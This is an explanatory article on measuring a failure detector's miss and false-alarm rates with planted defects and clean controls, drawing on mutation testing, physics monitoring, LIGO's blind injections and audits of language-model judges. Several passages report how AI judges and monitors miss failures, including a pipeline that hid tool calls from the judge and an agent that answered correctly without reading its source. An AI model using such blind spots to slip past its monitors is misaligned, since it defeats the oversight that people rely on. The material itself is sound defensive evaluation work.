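# Validating a failure detector with injected defects and clean controls

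## What a detector's reported failure rate does and does not say

A failure detector is any procedure that inspects a case, such as one run of a program or one answer from a chatbot, and labels it as failed or not failed. Examples include a software test suite, a monitor that watches a server's logs, and a language model prompted to assess an output or a run, which is called a judge. People who run a detector usually divide the number of cases it flags by the total number of cases and report the result as the system's failure rate.

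A detector's reported failure rate depends on both the system's failures and the detector's own errors. The detector misses some failures and raises false alarms on cases where nothing went wrong. Validating it means measuring both kinds of error before relying on the reported rate. To measure misses, a tester runs the detector on injected defects, which are faults the tester deliberately put into cases, so the correct verdict is known. To measure false alarms, the tester runs it on clean controls, which are cases that contain no failure of the relevant kind.

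### Two error rates and one identity

A detector can flag a real failure or miss it, and it can raise a false alarm on a clean case or correctly let it pass. The detection rate is the share of real failures it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean cases it flags.

In medicine, the detection rate is called sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity. Balayla (2024), in *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability*, defines sensitivity as a test's ability to identify people who have a disease and specificity as its ability to identify people who do not. Machine-learning papers often use "recall" for sensitivity.

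These two rates have different denominators, true failures for one and clean cases for the other, and neither denominator is the full set of cases. The reported rate does use the full set: it is the share of all cases that the detector flags. The true rate is the share that really failed. One identity connects all four quantities:

reported rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

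The product before the plus sign represents real failures that the detector caught, and the product after it represents clean cases it flagged by mistake. Balayla gives the same equation for the share of positive tests in a population and calls that share "apparent prevalence".

Rearranging the terms makes the behaviour easier to see:

reported rate = false-alarm rate + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × true rate

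The reported failure rate rises in a straight line with the true failure rate, from the false-alarm rate when nothing fails to the detection rate when everything does. A detector that raises false alarms therefore reports a nonzero failure rate even for a flawless system. The slope of the line is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which statisticians call Youden's J. It determines how much the reported rate changes when the true rate changes. With a slope of 0.2, a rise of ten percentage points in the true failure rate raises the reported rate by two points.

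### A worked example

In this invented example, two detectors each monitor 1,000 runs of a different system. Detector A's system fails in 2% of runs, and the detector catches 90% of those failures and raises false alarms on 5% of clean runs. Detector B's system fails in 10% of runs, and the detector catches 20% of those failures and never raises a false alarm.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
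| Runs that really failed | 20 | 100 |
| Failures flagged | 18 | 20 |
| Failures missed | 2 | 80 |
| Clean runs flagged | 49 | 0 |
| Reported rate | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| True rate | 2% | 10% |

The system that detector B checks fails five times as often as the other system, but its reported failure rate makes it look about three times better. Even though nobody has miscalculated or hidden anything, anyone who compares the two systems on their reported rates will choose the one that fails more often.

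A's report is too high by a factor of more than three even though A is, by most standards, the better detector. The reason is that 98% of its runs are clean, so a small false-alarm rate applies to a very large group. Of A's 67 flags only 18 are real, which is 27%. The general formula, which Balayla derives from Bayes' theorem, divides the real flags by all the flags:

share of flags that are real = (detection rate × true rate) ÷ reported rate

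Medicine calls the share of flags that are real the positive predictive value, and it can change greatly with the system's true failure rate even if the detector stays the same. If A watched a system that failed half the time, 95% of its flags would be real. At a true failure rate of 10% the share would be 67%, and at one failure in a thousand it would be under 2%. Balayla also gives a formula for the point where the curve of positive predictive value against the true failure rate bends most sharply. For a detector with A's error rates, that point is at a true failure rate of about 19%, and below it the positive predictive value drops quickly. Many monitored systems fail far less often than that.

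Detector A overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below one third and understates it when the true rate is above one third. At exactly one third, its misses and false alarms cancel, so it reports the correct rate. Because the bias depends on the true rate, which the detector is meant to measure, one cannot learn the direction of the bias once and then correct for it by eye.

### Why one test cannot replace the other

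Both errors need to be measured, because a useless detector can score perfectly on either one alone. A detector that flags every case has a perfect detection rate, and one that never flags anything has no false alarms. Both have a slope of zero in the identity, so the failure rate they report stays the same whatever the system does. A detector that flags 30% of cases at random is less obviously useless. If it is tested only on injected defects, it appears to be a weak detector that catches 30% of failures. Testing it on clean controls shows that it flags 30% of those too, so it cannot distinguish failures from clean cases.

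This matters most when a detector reports zero failures. That can happen because the system never fails and the detector raises no false alarms, or because the detector is broken. A monitor that reads an empty log file will report zero failures for any system, and so will a judge whose replies go through a script that records "pass" whenever it cannot parse them. Running the detector for longer does not distinguish a working detector from a broken one, but if it misses even one injected defect that it should catch, that shows it is broken.

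Checking a detector's flags by hand reveals its false alarms but not its misses. A reviewer who read detector A's 67 flags would find the 49 false ones. A reviewer who read detector B's flags would find that all of them were real and be reassured, even though B had missed 80 failures among the 980 runs it let pass. Finding those failures requires reading unflagged runs, and when failures are rare, the reviewer has to read many runs to find each one. Detector A missed two failures among 933 unflagged runs, or about one for every 467 runs read. Planting failures avoids that search because the tester already knows where they are.

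### Error seeding

Planting failures goes back at least to software engineering in the 1970s, where programmers used it for a slightly different purpose, estimating how many errors remained in a program after debugging. A 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, traces the suggestion to internal memoranda by H. D. Mills and explains it by analogy with counting fish. A biologist catches some fish, tags them, puts them back and later catches a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch carries tags, the tagged fish are probably about a fifth of the population. In the software version, someone adds a known number of artificial errors to the program, and a debugger looks for errors without knowing which are artificial.

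Suppose a program contains N errors, native and seeded together, of which t are seeded. The debugger finds s errors, of which c are seeded. If seeded and native errors are equally easy to find, c/s should roughly equal t/N, which gives the estimate N = s × t ÷ c. In the report's example, a program has 80 native errors and 20 seeded ones, and the debugger finds 25 errors, of which 6 are seeded. The estimate is 25 × 20 ÷ 6, or about 83 errors in total. Subtracting the 20 seeded errors leaves about 63 native ones, compared with the true figure of 80.

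A shorter calculation gives the same number. The debugger found 6 of the 20 seeded errors, a detection rate of 30%, and 19 native errors. If 19 is 30% of the native errors, there are about 63 of them. Used this way, seeding measures the detection rate of a detector (here a person), and that rate is then used to correct the number of native errors the detector found.

The example also shows how rough the result can be. Had the debugger found 5 seeded errors among the 25, the estimate would have been exactly right; 4 would have given 105 native errors. The report models the search as drawing balls from an urn without replacement, and under that model c in this example has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 1.7. Finding 3 or 7 seeded errors would therefore be unremarkable, and those two results give native estimates of 147 and 51. If the debugger finds none of the seeded errors, the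 formula divides by zero. That seems to me the proper outcome—

a search that turned up none of the planted errors gives no basis for saying how many others remain.

The estimate of native errors assumes that seeded and native errors are equally hard to find, and the report acknowledges that this may not hold. It describes a general impression that some errors are easy for any debugger to find while others are consistently hard. If the seeded errors are the easy kind, the 30% is too high and the estimate of native errors is too low. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) calls the necessary assumptions "troubling" and warns against placing much confidence in the result, though it still considers an estimate with known weaknesses better than a guess.

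Seeding in this form also treats everything the debugger reports as a real error, which sets the false-alarm rate in the identity to zero. If 4 of the 19 native finds were mistaken, the same arithmetic on the remaining 15 would give an estimate of 50 errors, 13 fewer than before. The assumption is fairly safe for a human debugger who has to fix each error, because a false report tends to come to light during the repair, but an automated detector has no such check.

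Later teaching material focuses on the detector itself. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) presents the share of seeded faults found so far as a way to calibrate a testing process, again provided the seeded faults are representative of actual ones.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing uses fixed rules to generate artificial errors mechanically, whereas error seeding does not specify where the errors come from. According to Offutt and Untch's *Mutation 2000*, Richard Lipton proposed the initial concepts in a class term paper in 1971, and researchers generally cite *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) as the seminal paper.

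Later work on other kinds of detector borrows the vocabulary of mutation testing. A mutation operator is a rule that makes one kind of small change to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", swapping one arithmetic operator for another, or deleting a statement. Each changed copy is a mutant. The tester first runs the test cases on the original program and confirms that its outputs are correct, then runs them on every mutant. A test case kills a mutant when the mutant's output differs from the original's. Mutants that no test case kills are called live, or surviving.

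A mutant can survive because the tests are weak. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes cases where no test runs the changed code, cases where a test runs it but the program's internal state stays correct, and cases where the state becomes incorrect but the tests do not detect the error. A mutant can also survive because the change does not affect the program's behavior. No test can kill this kind of mutant, which is called an equivalent mutant.

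Equivalent mutants are the reason for the denominator in the mutation score, which DeMillo (1980), in *Mutation Analysis as a Tool for Software Quality Assurance*, defines as follows:

mutation score = killed mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

A mutation score is a detection rate in which the injected defects are mutants and the detector is a test suite. An equivalent mutant contains no failure, so counting it as a miss would wrongly lower the rate. No general procedure can decide whether a given mutant is equivalent, so in practice someone often has to check by hand.

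In a small example, *Fault-Based Testing* runs a suite of seven test cases against four mutants of a C program that converts line endings between the Unix, DOS and Macintosh conventions. The suite kills one mutant, for a score of 25%. One of the survivors replaces a check that a counter has reached or passed a limit with a check that it equals the limit. The counter only goes up by one, so the two checks behave identically and the mutant is equivalent to the original program. Excluding this mutant raises the score to 33%.

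An eighth test case, a file that mixes DOS and Unix line endings, was meant to kill both remaining mutants but killed only one. The other survived because the original program failed on that file in the same way. One of the textbook's authors had been using the program regularly and believed it was correct. Comparing a mutant with its original is reliable only where the original is correct.

In DeMillo's account, a vendor gives an evaluator some software together with test cases as evidence that it works, and the evaluator scores that evidence. The ideal would be an objective probability that the program is correct, but DeMillo considers that infeasible and settles for a measure of how good the tests are. In much the same way, the score from validating a failure detector describes the detector, and learning about the system requires solving the identity for the true rate.

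Using small mechanical changes to stand in for programmers' mistakes depends on two assumptions. The first is the competent programmer hypothesis, that a competent programmer's program is either correct or close to a correct one, which Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) state in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. The second is the coupling effect, DeMillo and colleagues' observation that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too.

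DeMillo reports an experiment on the coupling effect with six Cobol programs. For each program, the experimenters built tests that killed every non-equivalent simple mutant, then combined simple mutants at random into 50,000 pairs. At most five non-equivalent pairs per program survived. In a harder version with 10,000 pairs of related changes, 19 pairs survived for one program and three or fewer for each of the others. This is good evidence that tests which catch simple mutants also catch combinations of them. The experiment used only mutants, so it doesn't show whether mutants resemble real faults.

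The method stayed mostly in research for a long time. Offutt and Untch blame weak economic incentives, poor integration of unit testing into development and the lack of affordable automation. Industry now uses it too. Wang and colleagues describe deployments at Meta and Google, and language models now write some of the mutants.

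## Injecting defects to measure what the detector catches

An arm is a group of test cases that all received the same treatment. In the defect arm, every case contains an injected defect, and the share of cases the detector flags is an estimate of its detection rate. This estimate will be too low if some of the defects are harmless or leave no trace in the detector's input. It will probably be too high if the tester injects only defects that the detector's author had in mind.

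Building the arm takes seven steps:

1. List the types of failure the detector is supposed to catch.
2. Write a mutation operator for each type.
3. Make one change per case.
4. Confirm that the changed case really is a failure.
5. Confirm that the change appears in what the detector reads.
6. Decide, before running anything, what counts as a catch.
7. Report the detection rate by type and severity of defect.

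### Turning claims into operators

*ARGUS* (Benslama, 2026) illustrates the first three steps. It describes a framework for monitoring the equipment used in particle-physics experiments. Physicists also call this equipment a detector, but here a failure detector is a program that monitors it. Benslama tested two failure detectors on the same injected faults. One is a set of fixed rules, called cuts, that flag a channel (the readout of a single sensor) as dead, noisy, drifting, uncalibrated or missing. The other is a machine-learning model that trains on earlier runs and flags channels whose measurements look unusual.

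The operators cover eight kinds of fault, and each alters a channel's raw waveform by an adjustable amount. The saturation operator, for example, clips 5%, 20% or 50% off the top of every pulse. Benslama deliberately included some settings that are too subtle to detect. The operators have 34 settings in total, and each setting produced 80 faulty rows, where a row is one channel in one run, for a total of 2,720. Benslama also included 80 clean rows. All of the data came from a simulated instrument.

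Each faulty row contains one fault. If a row had two, we couldn't tell from a flag which one the monitor had detected, and one might hide the other, since a dead channel has no pulses to clip. The cuts compare a channel with its neighbours and with its own history. Benslama kept those reference values fixed during injection, because a fault in one channel doesn't change them in a real experiment.

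An arm can contain many defects and still test very little. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, studied a language-model agent that looks up values in the datasheets of electronic components. During development they found a model that gave correct values without opening the datasheet, so they wrote a detector for such silent failures. One rule flags runs in which the agent never called a tool for navigating the document, and the other flags runs in which it navigated but never searched the text or extracted a table. To test the rules, Ye and Lin took 25 values and ran the agent twice on each, once without the navigation tools and once without the search and table tools, then set the final answer to the correct value. The detector caught all 50 failures.

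Ye and Lin call this recall "by construction", because the planted faults removed exactly the tool calls that the rules check for. A perfect score was therefore nearly guaranteed, though the test does show that the rules run and can read the log. In 100 further runs, they tried faults that matched the rules less closely: the tools worked but returned either nothing or pages from the wrong datasheet. The agent answered in only eight of those runs, and every answer was wrong. Neither rule could flag these answers, because the agent had made the calls that the rules check for.

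The detector in the benchmark also differs from the one that engineers at the chipmaker Infineon use. The Infineon version lacks the rule about searching and tables, and it has two rules that the benchmark never tested. One of these searches the document for the source text the agent quoted, but it raises a flag only when the search crashes. If the search runs and finds nothing, as it would with an invented quotation, the rule raises no flag. No rule has fired in live use, and Ye and Lin point out that this clean record doesn't show whether the quotation check works. One planted run with an invented quotation would test it. The list in step 1 should therefore come from the detector that people rely on.

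### Reach, infect and propagate

A planted fault doesn't always cause a failure. Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, give three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a failure. The program has to execute the faulty code, that code has to corrupt the program's internal data, and the corrupted data has to affect the output. Testers call these conditions reach, infect and propagate.

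Mirian-Hosseinabadi (2024), in *Formal Analysis of Reachability, Infection and Propagation Conditions in Mutation Testing*, works through a function that checks whether a whole number is even. If the number is negative, the function first flips its sign. The mutant sets the number to zero instead.

| Input | Original program | Mutant | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | keeps 7, reports odd | keeps 7, reports odd | The faulty line never runs |
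| −4 | changes it to 4, reports even | changes it to 0, reports even | The data is wrong, the output is right |
| −3 | changes it to 3, reports odd | changes it to 0, reports even | The output is wrong |

This fault changes the output only when the input is a negative odd number. Strong mutation testing, the original kind, compares only outputs, so it requires an input like −3. Weak mutation testing compares the program's internal state immediately after the changed statement, so −4 is enough. The weak version takes less computation because mutants don't all have to run to the end, but it counts a test as detecting a fault even if the fault never affects the output. *Goal-Oriented Mutation Testing with Focal Methods* (2018) cites empirical evidence that strong mutation is more powerful.

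Voas and Miller estimate each condition separately. For reach, they count how many randomly chosen inputs make the program run a given line. For infection, they mutate the line and count how often the program's data differs afterwards. In their example, it differs in 345 of 1,000 executions. For propagation, they pause the program after the line, overwrite a variable with a random value and resume. In their example, the output changes 3 times in 10. If both figures applied to the same line, a fault there would change the output in only about a tenth of the executions that reached it. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) warns that faults whose effects stay inside the program can go unnoticed until a slight change in the environment exposes them.

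A test can miss a wrong output if it doesn't check the incorrect part. According to *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019), Li and Offutt therefore added a fourth condition, that the test must reveal the failure by checking that part of the output.

The same conditions help sort a detector's misses. Suppose a tester corrupts one price in a shop's database to test a judge that reads transcripts of a shopping agent. If the agent never looks up that product, it never reaches the fault. If the agent sees the wrong price but makes the same purchase it would have made anyway, nothing has failed. If the wrong price leads to a bad purchase but the transcript leaves out prices, the failure is real, but the judge cannot detect it. A miss counts against the judge only if the transcript contained evidence of the failure and the judge still passed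 the run.

Cases where nothing failed should be excluded from the denominator, as equivalent mutants are. A bad purchase with no price in the transcript should be included only if the tester is measuring logging and judging together, rather than the judge alone. A test suite is different because it includes the choice of inputs, so a non-equivalent mutant counts as missed if no test runs the mutated line.

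### Making sure the planted defect is a defect

A tester knows the correct verdict on a planted defect only if the planting worked. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes a case where the planting failed. The study tested how well three language-model judges could pick the correct one of two answers about a Turkish text. Another language model had written both answers, one meant to be faithful to the text and the other meant to be wrong. One judge scored 64%, compared with 96% on an English benchmark. Its weakness on Turkish first appeared in 50 items and persisted in 500. Ballı found a plausible explanation in what was known about the judge's training data. The weakness then disappeared when a different model wrote the answers, and Ballı took this as evidence of an interaction between the writing model and the judge.

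These results were not real. The program applied the same five-token limit to judging and writing. A token is a word or part of one, so five are enough to reply "A" or "B" but not to write an answer. When Ballı read the answers that were meant to be wrong, 81% began with a cut-off pleasantry such as "Of course", 12% were exact copies of the correct answer, and the rest were other fragments. After Ballı fixed the limit and tightened the writing prompt, the judge scored 100%.

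Ballı explains the episode with a concept from software testing, the test oracle, which is a procedure that decides whether an output is correct. The oracle problem is that often no easy one exists. A deterministic edit has a fixed relation to the original text, so a script can serve as the oracle by comparing the two, whereas a defect written by a language model has no such relation. To demonstrate the difference, Ballı wrote a script that changes the first number in a sentence, then made it silently skip some sentences. A string comparison sorted all 50 results correctly, 30 changed and 20 untouched.

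That contrast is slightly overstated. The same string comparison would have caught the 12% of written defects that were exact copies, and a word count would have pointed to many of the others. Ballı noticed that one model's wrong answers averaged about two words and the other's about 45, but took this as a reason the judge found them hard. A string comparison also proves only that the text changed. Changing "about 1,000 people" to "about 1,001 people" would pass it without making the sentence false. Deterministic edits still have an advantage, because a tester can determine once whether the rule always produces an error, but has to check written defects one at a time.

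For written defects, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from each condition before computing any statistics. The number comes from a short formula. If a share p of the items is faulty, the number of items a tester has to read for a probability C of seeing at least one faulty item is

n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

A 99% chance of finding at least one faulty item requires reading 13 items if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are. Reading 20 items will therefore expose a badly broken generator like Ballı's. If only 5% of the items are faulty, 20 readings have a 36% chance of finding none, but the effect of missing them is fairly small. Even if the detector correctly passes every faulty item, its measured detection rate falls by at most five percentage points.

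### Making sure the detector can see it

A case can contain a defect that never reaches the detector's input. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, audited a pipeline in which language-model judges assessed individual steps by tool-using agents. The program that converted each recorded run into a text file for the judge copied the agent's messages but left out its tool calls. Many steps consisted only of a tool call, so 53 of the 60 assessed steps were blank. The pipeline's integrity checks still passed because they compared each file with a stored hash (a short fingerprint of its contents) that had been computed from the already incomplete file.

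The judges' answers didn't reveal the problem. Of the 60 steps, 30 were errors and 30 were correct. When the files stopped at the step being judged, a judge running on Claude Opus 5 flagged 2 of the 30 errors. After Xia and colleagues restored the tool calls, it flagged 20, so measuring its detection rate on the broken files would have given 7% instead of 67%. For every blank error step, the judge had replied that it could not decide, and the pipeline counted that as no flag.

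Other judges flagged blank steps anyway. One running on GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 20 of the 26 blank errors (77%), but it also flagged 22 of the 27 blank correct steps (81%).

The direct way to check that a planted change reaches the detector is to replace the detector with a stub, a dummy program that records its input, and look for the change in the recording. Xia and colleagues ran 19 constructed faults through the pipeline with a stub in the judge's place, and in 14 of them the stub read altered or out-of-date files. They then added three controls, one of which stops the pipeline when an earlier step fails. With all three in place, the pipeline halted before the stub read anything in 18 of the 19 cases. The remaining fault was a leftover script that never ran.

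A detector can also receive an injected change in its input without using it. *Design-Time Conformance Checking for Pulse-Level Quantum Control* (Malarchick, 2026) describes a checker that uses a file of a quantum device's limits to decide whether a program of control pulses can run on that device. Malarchick tested the checker by comparing its verdicts with those of the hardware vendors' own compilers on the same programs. To find out how much this comparison could catch, Malarchick then planted 742 single-change defects in the checker and its limit files. On the channels that the test programs covered, six defects went undetected because no program exercised them.

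Malarchick found ten real defects in the checker and its files, seven through the comparison and three through fault injection. One kind, a field that the checker accepted but never enforced, recurred three times. In one instance, a limit file recorded that a signal generator checks a frequency only after a mixing stage. The checker loaded this entry but ignored it, so it accepted four programs that the vendor's compiler rejects. Malarchick added an automatic test that fails whenever the checker loads a field but never uses it, and the first run found three more such fields. The test complements fault injection and takes little effort because it needs no planted defects.

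### What counts as a catch

The loosest criterion counts any flag on a defective case, while a stricter one requires the flag to identify the planted defect. Xia and colleagues' audit shows how much this choice can matter. The pipeline had two software checkers, whose writers had worked separately but used the same list of requirements. Across 34 planted violations detectable by both, one checker exited with an error in 32 cases and the other in 33, but their error messages pointed to the violated requirement in 23 and 30 cases, respectively. In the other flagged cases, the checker reported a different problem or crashed.

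So the first checker's detection rate is either 94% or 68%. If its only job is to stop a bad run, a crash does that too, and 94% is the appropriate figure. Someone who has to repair the fault or count failures by type needs the 68%. Reporting both costs nothing. (Both checkers missed a tool result with no matching call, because each verified that every call had a result and neither verified the reverse.)

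The loose criterion also credits a detector for flags unrelated to the defect, as the judge with the blank steps shows. The strict criterion partly prevents this, but if the detector's explanations are free text, someone has to decide whether they match the defect.

The tester also needs a rule for replies such as "cannot decide". These can reasonably count as misses in the detection rate, but they should also have a separate column, because in Xia and colleagues' pipeline they were the best clue that the input was broken.

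Testers also need a rule for defects that develop slowly. In a separate ARGUS test, Benslama planted defects in seven channels. According to the abstract, the cuts detected every planted defect, but in the detailed results they flagged six of the seven channels. The seventh drifted so slowly that it had not crossed the threshold when the data ended. A tester could exclude that channel because the cuts had nothing to flag yet, or count it as a miss because another ARGUS monitor, which follows trends, did flag it. Either choice is defensible if made in advance, but making it afterwards lets the tester partly choose the score.

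### Results by type and severity

On the 2,720 faulty rows, ARGUS's cuts caught 33.2% and its learned monitor 53.9%. Neither monitor flagged any of the clean rows. Benslama's breakdown by fault tells a user much more than the totals:

| Fault | What the operator does | Rows | Cuts | Learned monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dead channel | removes 80% or all of the signal | 160 | 54% | 100% |
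| Random noise | adds white noise | 400 | 57% | 94% |
| Burst noise | adds an oscillation and spikes | 320 | 59% | 88% |
| Gain shift | rescales the pulses and the calibration constant | 640 | 62% | 45% |
| Saturation | clips the tops of the pulses | 240 | 0% | 56% |
| Afterpulse | adds delayed copies of each pulse | 320 | 0% | 30% |
| Reduced light | shrinks the pulses only | 320 | 0% | 22% |
| Peak shift | moves the pulses in time | 320 | 0% | 21% |

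The cuts use only three quantities: the share of good pulses, the background noise and the calibration constant. Tuning them would therefore not remove the four zeros. Saturation changes none of these quantities, so the cuts would miss it at any severity. The cuts catch 62% of gain shifts but no cases of reduced light, because both operators rescale the pulses but only gain shift also changes the calibration constant. Benslama notes that a user could add a rule for saturation and measure how well it works with the same injected faults on the same day.

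The totals depend on the mix of defects as well as on the monitors. Gain shift accounts for almost a quarter of the rows because its operator has eight settings. If each of the eight faults counted equally, the cuts would score 29% and the learned monitor 57%. On the four faults that the cuts can respond to, the scores are about 59% and 73%. All of these summaries are correct, and which to use depends on which faults a user expects and how often.

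The choice of severities also affects a detector's average. The gain-shift rows include changes of only 5% in either direction, which Benslama expected both monitors to miss, and adding more settings like these could lower any detector's average. An average can also hide differences between settings. The cuts' 54% on dead channels could mean that they catch nearly every fully dead channel and very few at 80% suppression, or about half of each. Benslama therefore plots the detection rate against severity for every fault to show where each monitor starts to respond.

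### Blind injection

In a blind injection, the people operating the detector don't know whether anyone has planted a defect. Blinding matters when people are part of the detection process, because they may put in more or less effort if they know a case is a test. It makes little difference to a fixed rule, which treats a planted defect like any other.

The best-known example comes from physics and involves detecting a signal rather than a fault. LIGO, which runs two gravitational-wave observatories in the United States, has published an account of a 2010 exercise with its European counterpart, Virgo. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space produced, for instance, when black holes merge, and nobody had yet detected one directly. The analysts had agreed that a few colleagues could secretly add fake signals to the data and keep the details in an envelope until the analysis was complete.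 The envelope could also be empty, meaning no signals had been added. According to *LIGO Virgo firedrills*, a presentation on these exercises, only three or four people knew the contents. The instruments recorded the injections in separate data channels, which the analysts had promised not to open.

The strong signal that appeared on 16 September 2010 was fake, but the scientists analysing it learned this only when they opened the envelope on 14 March 2011. Within minutes of the signal's appearance, those on duty recognised the pattern they expected from a merger. They alerted partner telescopes, which searched for an afterglow. Teams spent months looking for an instrumental explanation and calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, and the collaborations voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough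 to publish.

Keeping the injections secret discouraged wishful thinking. Scientists who hoped for a Nobel Prize had to consider that the signal might be planted, and those who wanted to go to bed could not assume that it was. According to a talk by LIGO (2017), whatever a scientist's prior belief, the possibility of an injection "gave him or her reason to doubt it".

The exercise also revealed mistakes in the injection itself. The analysts had concluded that two black holes had merged in the direction of Canis Major. According to the envelope, the team had meant to inject a merger of a neutron star and a black hole in a different part of the sky. Within hours, the collaboration traced the discrepancy to the injection software, which used an outdated signal model and had a sign error for one of the instruments. Once the analysts accounted for both errors, they recovered the correct values.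 Without the envelope's record of the intended signal, nobody could have noticed that the injected one was wrong.

A single blind injection provides very little information about a detection rate, because after one success in one attempt, the 95% lower confidence bound is only 5%. LIGO and Virgo also test their searches on many simulated signals that they don't keep secret, and those tests can measure a rate. The blind injection tested things the routine tests don't, such as whether hundreds of people would investigate an alarm properly and agree on what it meant.

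## Clean controls to measure false alarms

Any flag on a clean control is a false alarm. Some false alarms are random, some come from features of ordinary cases, and some come from the way the tester prepared the case. One kind of control can't separate these causes, so a careful tester uses several kinds.

### Five controls for one line of code

Suppose a judge reviews an online shop's code, and one function decides whether a customer is an adult. The correct line is `age >= 18`, where the age is a whole number. The tester injects a defect by changing the line to `age > 18`, which turns away customers who are exactly 18. Five controls for this defect are:

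| Control | What the judge reads | What the control measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same case again | `age >= 18`, a second time | Random variation in the verdict |
| Untouched original | `age >= 18` | The ordinary false-alarm rate |
| Neutral change | `years >= 18` | Reaction to change as such |
| Near miss | `age > 17` | Reaction to features that resemble the defect |
| Harmless edit by the injecting tool | `age >= 18`, in the tool's formatting | Recognition of the tool's traces |

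Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a judge can give different verdicts on the same case. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two judges' verdicts flipped when they saw the same case repeatedly. At temperature 1 the flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, and at temperature zero it fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. The paper suggests that the remaining flips come from the provider's servers, for instance from rounding differences. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found variation at temperature zero ranging from 0.13% for a Claude Haiku judge to 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 40% on close calls.

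Testers need to account for random variation when interpreting the other controls. If a judge randomly flags a correct function 5% of the time, two runs on that function will disagree 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time. A tester who renames a variable in ten functions and gets one new flag has therefore learned almost nothing about whether renaming affects the verdict. Stable verdicts can still be wrong, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

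**Untouched originals** give the false-alarm rate to use in the identity for the reported rate, provided they resemble the clean cases the detector will be used on. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (Amin, Watanobe and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on 134 programs that a programming contest had accepted as correct. Each judge read the problem and the program and estimated the probability that the contest would accept the program. If an estimate below 50% counts as a flag, GPT-5.2 flagged 75 of the 134, a false-alarm rate of 56%. The other three judges flagged between 16 and 50.

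**Neutral change.** Amin and colleagues also made two kinds of neutral change to these programs. They added a comment, or they replaced `i++` with `++i` in the header of a loop, where both simply add one to a counter. They then counted how often the judge's estimate fell by more than 0.05, using only programs the judge had originally put at 50% or above:

| Judge | Neutral changes scored | Estimates that fell |
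| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 129 | 1 (0.8%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 179 | 14 (8%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 92 | 11 (12%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 180 | 27 (15%) |

These percentages aren't false-alarm rates, because an estimate can fall from 0.95 to 0.85 without changing the verdict. Some of the drops are probably random too, since Amin and colleagues saw estimates differ between identical copies of a program at temperature zero. The results still show why both controls are useful. GPT-5.2 flagged more than half of the correct programs but seldom reacted to neutral changes in the ones it accepted, so most of its false alarms must have another cause. DeepSeek reacted to neutral changes most often, yet it was the best of the four models at telling accepted from rejected submissions.

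Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted only once here, although it was at the top of the range for random variation in *Pinned and Still Unstable*. The two papers used different tasks and measured different things, but the contrast is a good reason to measure random variation on the task the detector will do.

A **near miss** is correct code that resembles an injected defect. For example, the line `age > 17` has the same strict comparison as the injected defect, but it is correct for whole numbers. A judge that flags any strict comparison beside an age limit would flag both. Equivalent mutants can serve as near misses, because a mutation operator produced them but they behave like the original. Amin and colleagues injected 348 defects, 35 of them in conditions where the change might have no effect, such as a tightened limit that excludes only a value the problem never allows. A tester who could prove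 such a mutant equivalent could move it from the defect arm to the clean arm. Near misses are difficult by design, so the flag rate on them shouldn't replace the ordinary false-alarm rate.

**Harmless edit by the injecting tool.** A program that injects defects may also reformat the file or drop its comments, and a language model that writes defects may leave its own style behind. A judge that recognises these traces will flag defective cases for the wrong reason, and its measured detection rate will be too high. To check for this, the tester has the same tool make a harmless edit to the original. Renaming a variable by hand wouldn't work, because it wouldn't leave the same traces. Similarly, *Uncontrolled pain*, on the design of pain studies, warns that a placebo group is not interchangeable with an untreated group.

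### Why the untouched original is too easy

Laboratory scientists call this kind of comparison a negative control. They repeat an experiment without its key ingredient, or they measure an outcome that the treatment can't affect. If the effect still appears, something else caused it. *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) popularised the term in epidemiology. Suppose a study finds that people vaccinated against flu die less often in winter. If they also die less often in summer, when there is little flu, they were probably healthier to begin with. Political scientists and economists call a related check a placebo test, according to *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*.

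*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions from Lipsitch and colleagues for a valid negative control. It must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study, and it must be open to the same biases as the variable it replaces. For a failure detector, the control must contain no failure but share every other feature of the defective cases that could trigger a flag. The untouched original meets the first condition but not the second, because it hasn't been edited. If the detector flags edited cases and passes unedited ones, a tester can't tell whether it responds to defects or to editing.

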